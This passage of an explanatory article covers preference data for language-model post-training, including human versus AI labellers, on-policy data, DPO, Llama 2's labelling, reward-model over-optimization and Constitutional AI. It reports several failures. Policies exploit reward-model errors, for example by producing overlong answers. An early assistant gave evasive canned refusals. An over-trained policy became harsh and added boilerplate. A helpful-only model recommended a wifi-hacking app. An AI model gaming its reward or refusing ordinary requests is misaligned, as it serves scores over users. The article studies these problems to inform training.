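# Human and AI feedback in preference data, and the case for on-policy data in synthetic post-training

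## What preference data is, and who supplies the answers and the labels

Each item of preference data has a prompt, two answers to it, and a *label*, the judgment of which answer is better. The answer judged better is called the *chosen* answer, the other is the *rejected* answer, and together they make a *preference pair*. Developers of large language models use preference data in *post-training*, all the training that turns a model able to predict text into a useful and well-behaved one.

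Comparisons are popular because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one from scratch. However, a label carries only relative information, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

In the early systems, the model being trained generated the two answers and paid workers labelled them. Since then, AI models have taken over much of the labelling, and the answers often come from models other than the one being trained. These are separate changes, and each may help or hurt, but they are easy to confuse because many developers made both at once.

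### One prompt's way through post-training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses preference data to adjust style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

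*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a recent tutorial (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of what the data looks like. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an expert writes a good reply that acknowledges the delay, gives a reason and names a new date. Training then raises the probability that the language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that reply.

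After SFT, the model can answer the student, though not always well. Developers then have it answer the same prompt twice. The model samples each answer from a probability distribution, so the two usually differ. One might resemble the expert's polite reply, while the other advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller reads both and picks the polite one.

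OpenAI's InstructGPT was the best-known early system to work this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it on the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors did the labelling. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for comparisons. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT contributed to that result, but labellers also preferred the finished models to versions trained only with SFT.

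### From labels to a trained model

Training needs a way to turn "this one is better" into a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, the *reward*, and that a higher score makes an answer more likely to win:

$$\Pr(y_1\ \text{beats}\ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the polite email scores one point more than the rude one, it wins about 73% of comparisons; if it scores two points more, it wins about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves these percentages unchanged.

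In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. They choose $\phi$ so that the formula gives high probability to the labels they collected. Then they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The objective is

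$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ means average) over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers the policy generates. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model, normally the one produced by SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

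The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it saw in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main reason, along with keeping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues, then at Stanford, also found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

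$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

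$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The formula averages over all the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The function $h$ compares the policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's. At the start of training the two models are the same, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the policy's probability for the polite email and halves it for the rude one. The loss on that pair then falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on the next update.

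DPO is much simpler to run because the policy doesn't generate answers during training, but this is also its weakness. Zeng and colleagues repeat a toy case in which the reference model gives two answers a probability of one half each and never gives a third. The dataset has one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has probability zero, however the policy splits the remaining probability between the first answer and the third, which isn't in the data. The KL-penalised objective keeps the third answer at probability zero, because the penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference model never gives.

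With DPO, it matters a good deal which answers are in the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues designed the method for pairs generated by the reference model, but they also expected people to reuse public datasets, whose answers come from another model. In that case, they first train the reference model to imitate the chosen answers, which partly closes the gap between the model and the data.

### Two separate choices

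The label can come from a person or from an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to compare or score answers. Reinforcement learning on AI labels is called RLAIF, with "AI" replacing the "human" in RLHF. The answers can come from the policy or from other models. All four combinations of label source and answer source are in use.

InstructGPT used human comparisons of its own models' answers, mostly from the SFT models and some from later versions. When DPO is run on a public human-labelled dataset, people still supply the labels, but the model being trained did not write the answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes online AI feedback (OAIF), in which the current model writes two answers at each training step and a language model picks the better one. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, an AI judge rates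 answers from a pool of other models.

| | The policy wrote the answers | Other models wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **People label** | InstructGPT | DPO on a reused public dataset |
| **An AI judge labels** | Online AI feedback (OAIF) | UltraFeedback |

A comparison isolates a cause only if it stays within one row or one column. If a model trained on UltraFeedback is better or worse than one trained InstructGPT's way, we can't attribute the difference to either the labeller or the writer alone, because both changed.

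The table leaves out labels that come from programs. When a program can check the answer, a correct solution can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, without a human or AI judge. The dispute over human and AI judges is about answers that programs can't check.

RLHF uses answers at two stages, and their sources can differ. The reward model is first trained on preference pairs, which can come from any model. During reinforcement learning, the policy always writes the answers and the reward model scores them. A developer can therefore train a policy on its own answers using a reward model that was never trained on answers from that policy.

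### On-policy and online

*On-policy* data consists of answers written by the model in training or a recent version of it. *Off-policy* data comes from other models or from people. *Online* and *offline* describe the training procedure. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024), an offline algorithm takes its answers from a fixed dataset, while an online one samples them from the current policy, and both can use the same loss.

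Under that definition, online training is automatically on-policy, and much of the literature treats the words as synonyms. *Humanline* (2025) says it follows common usage in shortening "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline". In practice, though, "online" and "on-policy" don't always mean the same thing.

In large training runs, training can be online even though an earlier version of the policy wrote the answers. Generating long answers is slow, and much of the hardware that updates the model would sit idle if it had to wait for them. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a framework that generates answers and updates the model in parallel, so new answers keep arriving but come from a slightly older policy. The *LlamaRL* team found that this had a negligible effect once they corrected for the mismatch. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that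 when answers are very stale, a handful of samples can dominate each update, and it proposes a method that keeps training stable with answers up to 128 updates old.

In the opposite case, which is just as common, a team samples pairs from its SFT model once, labels them and runs DPO on the fixed set. This procedure is offline, but the data is on-policy at the first update and becomes less so as the policy changes. Iterative DPO falls between offline and online training because it collects a new batch after each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such methods only partially online and notes that the batches may also contain off-policy answers.

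In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the newest version of the policy produced the data for each update. People who build preference datasets use the term more loosely. Lambert writes that in preference data it means the answers come from the current family of models. The term was even looser for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose "on-policy" preference data included some answers from the model in training and the rest from a larger pool of other models. Two papers that report a benefit from on-policy data may therefore have used quite different mixtures, so it is worth checking where each paper's answers came from before comparing them.

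### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that as of 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, in some cases above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 100,000 pairs would cost about $100,000 or more with people, possibly over $1 million, and less than $1,000 with an AI judge.

Buying labels takes time as well as money. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a labelling company as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Teams often throw out much of the early batches while they and the labellers work out what the instructions mean. The developer may also train a new version of the model during those six weeks, in which case the labels apply to answers from the old version.

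Cost links the choice of who supplies the answers to the choice of who labels them. On-policy data goes stale, so someone has to label new answers each time the policy changes a lot. Human labelling is slow and expensive, though Meta did this for its Llama 2 models. An AI judge can label new answers at every step, and according to the survey, OAIF uses one because human feedback is expensive. Cost therefore pushes developers who want fresh on-policy labels towards AI judges, regardless of how good the judges' labels are.

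### Noise and bias

Since the early debates about AI feedback, a common rule of thumb has been that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. *Noise* is error that averages out over many labels, and *bias* is error in a consistent direction, which does not average out.

Suppose that five people label the same pair, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

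$$10\,(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5\,(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5\approx 0.84$$

If labellers are each right on 70% of pairs and make their errors independently, a majority vote of five is right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 98%. If an AI judge is also right on 70% of pairs but always gives the same verdict on the same pair, taking the majority of five of its votes still gives the right answer only 70% of the time.

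Even without voting, scattered mistakes largely cancel, because a reward model fitted to thousands of pairs averages over similar cases. But the model learns a consistent mistake as part of what makes an answer good, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards it.

Measured agreement between labellers fits the first half of the rule. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so their labels could contain a lot of noise. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that used AI judges to simulate human labellers, GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time and people agreed with each other 66% of the time. By that measure the judge was about as good as another person. But its verdicts lacked the inconsistency of real labellers, and the project had to simulate a pool of annotators to reproduce it. The second half of the rule concerns whether the judge's disagreements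 with people all lean the same way, which agreement rates like these cannot show.

Human errors may not be independent either. Lambert lists several biases that human preference data can carry, including a preference for flattery and long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. If all five labellers prefer flattering answers, their majority vote will too. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose data the models were trained on. The small gap means that the models had learned mostly what the labellers had in common. The test can't distinguish good judgment from a shared bias, since all the labellers had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

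Some of the noise in preference labels comes from people having different preferences, not from labeling errors. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three people, each of whom ranks three answers consistently, but whose pooled votes form a cycle: the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two to one. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this cycle, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

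In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the rule colloquial and intuitive, and says that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI labels across all domains. In academic experiments, AI labels often do about as well as human labels, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The rule is therefore a hypothesis to be tested. If it is right, asking the same AI judge again should help little, while a modest number of human labels on the pairs that the judge gets wrong should help a lot.

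## Llama 2: human labels gathered afresh on each version of the model

While training the chat version of Llama 2, Meta paid people to compare the model's answers, and paid for new comparisons as the model changed. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. More than half of the total came from the final four batches.

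### One round of collection and training

A labeller wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model answered it. The variants used different temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, to make the answers more varied. The labeller chose one answer and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta ran helpfulness and safety as separate tasks and trained a reward model for each, since an answer can be both helpful and unsafe, such as clear instructions for making a bomb.

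As the batches of labels came in, Meta retrained the reward models and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. The early versions were trained using only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the model learns to imitate it. Later Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Each new version then wrote answers for the next labelling batch alongside the previous version, so Meta could also use the labels to check whether the new version was better.

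Touvron and colleagues collected new labels for each version of the model because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it has seen, and each round of training changes the answers. One of their tests fits this explanation. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed with the human label on 67.7% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, but on only 53.8% of Meta's, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the gap arose because Meta's pairs were harder. Meta's own reward model also did worse on them (63.2%, against 72.0% on Anthropic's), though its drop was smaller.

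Meta also kept public preference datasets in the reward models' training mix, because it had seen no harm from them and thought they might make the reward models harder to exploit. The third version of the chat model, which was trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. Meta used rejection sampling only on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones to imitate its answers, which were off-policy for them.

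On-policy comparisons also became less informative as the model improved. Labellers marked a growing share of pairs as negligibly different, because both answers were good. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of the pairs where they marked one answer as significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs they marked as negligibly different. A developer with a good model therefore gets less information from each label for the same price.

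With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters were more evenly split, giving the 70-billion-parameter model 36% wins and 31.5% ties. These results don't isolate the effect of the fresh answers, because over the same weeks the dataset grew, the labellers gained experience and the prompts became harder.

Anthropic had worked in a similar way a year earlier. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected 86,000 comparisons of answers from an initial model and 54,000 of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. The last 22,000 comparisons included answers from RLHF models, which the team retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowdworkers preferred the models from this last phase. To rule out dataset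 size as the explanation, the team also ran experiments that held it fixed, and they report that the results support collecting new comparisons on updated models. They warn, however, that their labellers probably improved during the project.

### How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns which features the preferred answers tended to have in the comparisons people made. If the longer answer was always better, the model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct for those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards longer answers, which soon exceed the length of any that labellers saw. At that length, extra words no longer help but still raise the score, so further training can make the answers worse even as their scores rise.

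A new batch of labels interrupts this. People see the overlong answers and reject them, and the retrained reward model learns where length stops helping. The policy can then improve further before it starts exploiting another error in the reward model.

The length example comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who separate this failure from a milder one. Even if the policy never leaves familiar ground, some answers score well because the reward model's random error happens to favour them. Let the score be true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Answers with score $s$ then have an average quality of

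$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, only half of each point gained in score is a real gain in quality, but quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame the policy's move away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

### The over-optimization curve

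Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a model instead. Their "gold" standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of a policy's answers, and the answer it scored higher in each pair counted as better. The team trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

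At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains from moving, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimization eats up the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the formula returns to zero, so the policy is no better than when it started.

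The team also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method was $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then checked its predictions with $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. In these runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. If the result holds, a penalty can stop the policy before the gold score peaks, but only a better reward model can raise that peak.

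The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Every round gains $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so the total is

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The benefit of renewal is $\beta d\log k$. Five rounds add about $1.6\,\beta d$ and 14 rounds about $2.6\,\beta d$, so later rounds add less. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues left for others to test. With $\alpha$ fixed, renewal does not reduce the loss from random error in this calculation.

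Human labels produce a similar gap. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the reward models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. This test could only detect errors that the two halves didn't share. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

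How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons its reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this relationship so that developers can limit the policy's movement based on the size of their dataset.

Gao and colleagues' gold model is correct by definition, so their experiment leaves out biases that human labellers share, such as a liking for flattery. Fresh human labels would repeat those biases.

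### When the reward model has a different origin

A reward model can also fit a policy badly because the two come from different models. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They checked whether reward models that score well on it also work well in training.

In a test of best-of-$n$ sampling, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

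They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. The model started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, compared with 60.3 for the DPO version of Tülu 3. Reward models that matched the policy raised it to about the DPO level, whether they had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. But reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct gave much worse results, and even top scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained only on a dataset with different prompts.

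The mismatch in origin was small by most standards, because Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 start from the same pretrained model, use the same tokenizer, and differ only in their post-training.

The over-optimization curve suggests why reward-model errors did less harm under best-of-$n$ sampling than under PPO. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only $\log 16-\tfrac{15}{16}\approx 1.8$, so the reward model scores answers that the original policy already writes fairly often. PPO can move the policy much further. As a precaution against such errors, Meta built Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that a reward model whose knowledge differed from the chat model's might favour made-up facts.

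Lambert, a co-author of *RewardBench 2*, cites it as evidence that preference data should be on-policy. The support is indirect, because the experiment varied the reward model's starting model and training dataset but didn't isolate the effect of the source of the answers. Later experiments with DPO do isolate that effect.

### Buying fresh comparisons

Lambert gives a 2026 price of $1 or more per label, so Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost at least $1.4 million. Scheduling is also a problem, because labelling companies have a limited number of skilled people and favour large or well-known customers. For mathematics and code, a buyer has to reserve labellers weeks ahead, so a team whose next model is late can't simply postpone the work.

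Teams often discard the early batches. According to Lambert, the goal in a six-week contract is for the model to improve visibly by week four or five. A first-time team may miss that goal and spend the remaining weeks collecting labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust. Labels that don't fit straight into the training pipeline often become outdated before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

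Few groups outside the large companies can collect new human labels for each version of a model. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write that online human feedback is usually infeasible for open-source developers, so they trained a preference model on public datasets to use in place of human labelers.

Another way to save money is to reuse the old labels that best fit the current policy. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) periodically retrained a reward model on 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, chosen because their answers resembled the policy's own. After two rounds, the four resulting policies won 53–59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 pairs, two of the four won 55% and the other two 41%. The judge was Gemini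 1.5 Pro and the policy was GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence that selecting old pairs can replace some new ones.

### How often labellers agree

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues had selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and hadn't screened them for agreement.

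Meta screened its labellers much more strictly. In one of four entry tests, applicants had to match the Meta team's judgments on more than 26 of 31 questions to pass. Touvron and colleagues report agreement between raters from their evaluation of the finished models, where three people judged each comparison. They used Gwet's AC2, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Agreement on safety ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

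So agreement depends heavily on the question and on how close the answers are.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: human labels on other models' answers

NVIDIA also used human labellers for its public dataset, but took the answers from 17 models, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people compared the answers. More than 6,400 people took part through Scale AI and Translated. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as software engineers for code.

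The dataset has a weighted Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.89. The team calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgments on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those were far apart. The figure looks far better than Meta's, but it measures agreement in the cleaned labels, not in the labellers' original judgments.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these pairs and used them for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With a reward model trained on the English part of the data, the Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. None of the 17 models that wrote the answers was a Llama model, so a policy can gain a great deal from human labels on answers it would not have written. However, the reward model started from the same Llama model as the policy, and that kind of match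 mattered in *RewardBench 2*. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version on fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers, so the experiment can't show whether those would have worked better.

The same reward model strongly favoured longer answers. In a test with one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was longer. A reward model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, yet the policy trained with it reached just 69.8 on Arena Hard. Some of the larger gain may therefore reflect a preference for length that the reward model and the AI judge share. The high agreement among the labels doesn't rule this out, because the labellers may all have favoured longer answers, or the longer answers may really have been better in these pairs and the reward model overgeneralised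 from them.

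## Constitutional AI and Google's RLAIF study: AI labels in place of human ones

Anthropic's first assistant often met sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had often rewarded evasion. Anthropic had asked them to choose the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is harmless. More labels collected under the same instructions would have strengthened the habit, and changing the instructions meant paying for new labels.

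In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced these labels with labels from a language model that applies a list of short written principles, called a *constitution*. A developer can change what training rewards by editing a sentence in the constitution and having the model label the data again.

### Critique and revision

The first stage begins with a model that Anthropic trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, so it helps with almost anything. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a pre-written instruction to identify what is harmful about its answer. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second instruction to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking.

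Each pair of instructions makes up one principle. The team wrote 16 principles and revised every answer four times, drawing one principle at random for each revision. They did this for 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

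The model's critiques were often wrong. In an example about shoplifting, its fourth critique was that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the conversation had not mentioned children. The first revision still usually removed most of the harmful content. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, but the team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

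### AI comparisons under a sampled principle

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model* receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles for comparing them, again drawn at random. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

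The label is a probability. If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of (A). A reward model can learn from such a *soft label* by minimizing

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $p$ is the label and $\Delta$ is the reward of (A) minus the reward of (B). The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so a label of 0.75 asks for a gap of about 1.1 points. A label of 1 asks for an ever larger gap, however close the two answers were. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

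Constitutional AI also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. After arguing for one answer, the model was almost always certain of its choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the label probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the implied reward gap between the two answers at about 0.4 points, led to better behaviour.

### Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

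Constitutional AI still used human labels. Its reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompts.

The AI and human labels also covered answers from different models. The AI compared answers from the model that was then trained with reinforcement learning, so this data was on-policy at the start. The human comparisons came from Anthropic's earlier project, so other models had written those answers. Bai and colleagues suspected that matching the answers to the policy helps, but they didn't test it. They also noted that AI feedback could automate the earlier project's regular relabelling.

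Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. But the test favoured it, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a harmless answer that explains its objections over one that evades the question. The human harmlessness labels were older than that instruction, so the model trained on them had learned to evade and was rated lower for it. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can change the training target cheaply with AI labels, but not whether people given the new instructions would have produced better or worse labels.

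When the team trained for too long against a reward model based partly on AI labels, the policy became harsh with users and added boilerplate to its answers to most harmful prompts, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using 16 of them instead of one. Drawing a principle at random makes the quirks of any single principle closer to noise, but it doesn't correct a quirk in how the feedback model applies all of them.

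### The constitution since 2022

By 2024 Anthropic was using a variant of the method to shape the character of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's description, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, Claude writes messages relevant to a character trait, answers each one in several ways, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic then uses these rankings as labels to train a preference model. People write the traits and adjust them by hand.

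In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which replaces the old list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic made the change because it now thinks models generalize better when they understand why they should act in a certain way. Claude uses the document to produce synthetic data, including conversations, answers in line with its values and "rankings of possible responses", all of which Anthropic says it can use to train future versions of Claude. The announcement gives no quantities, including the share of preference labels that now comes from AI. If one Claude model ranks its own answers and Anthropic trains the next model on them, the data is on-policy only in the loose sense that the answers come from the same family of models.

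Some uses of the constitution involve no preference labels. In another post from 2026, Anthropic reports good results from training on AI-written documents about the constitution, which resemble ordinary pretraining text.

Other researchers have changed where the principles come from and how much each one counts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) applies the Constitutional AI recipe to the small open model Mistral-7B, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. It compares principles grounded in people's reasons and values with principles inferred from an existing preference dataset. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turn a constitution into separate scoring criteria and use AI feedback to estimate a starting weight for each. A developer can then lower the weight of a criterion that carries a bias, such as flattery. The 2022 system had no such weights to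 adjust because it produced a single verdict per pair.

### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels with everything else held equal, which Bai and colleagues had never done. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took a public dataset of answer pairs with human labels. The summary dataset came from OpenAI and had about 92,000 pairs, and the two dialogue datasets came from Anthropic and had more than 40,000 pairs each. A language model then labelled the same pairs.

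The team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy with each. Other models had written the answers in both cases, so the experiment varies the labeller but not the source of the answers. The only other difference, a small one, is that the two reward models for summaries started from different checkpoints, each from the one that gave it the higher accuracy.

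The labeller was PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google language model from 2023. Google had fine-tuned it to follow instructions but had not trained it with reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version.

#### How the labeller worked

The labeller received instructions, the post or conversation, and two numbered answers. Lee and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label. They tried 11 prompts on summaries and 10 on each kind of dialogue. The best prompt for summaries defined coherence, accuracy and coverage in detail, much as instructions for human annotators do, and asked the labeller to explain its view before choosing. Adding worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples cut agreement with human labels from 77.4% to 69.8%.

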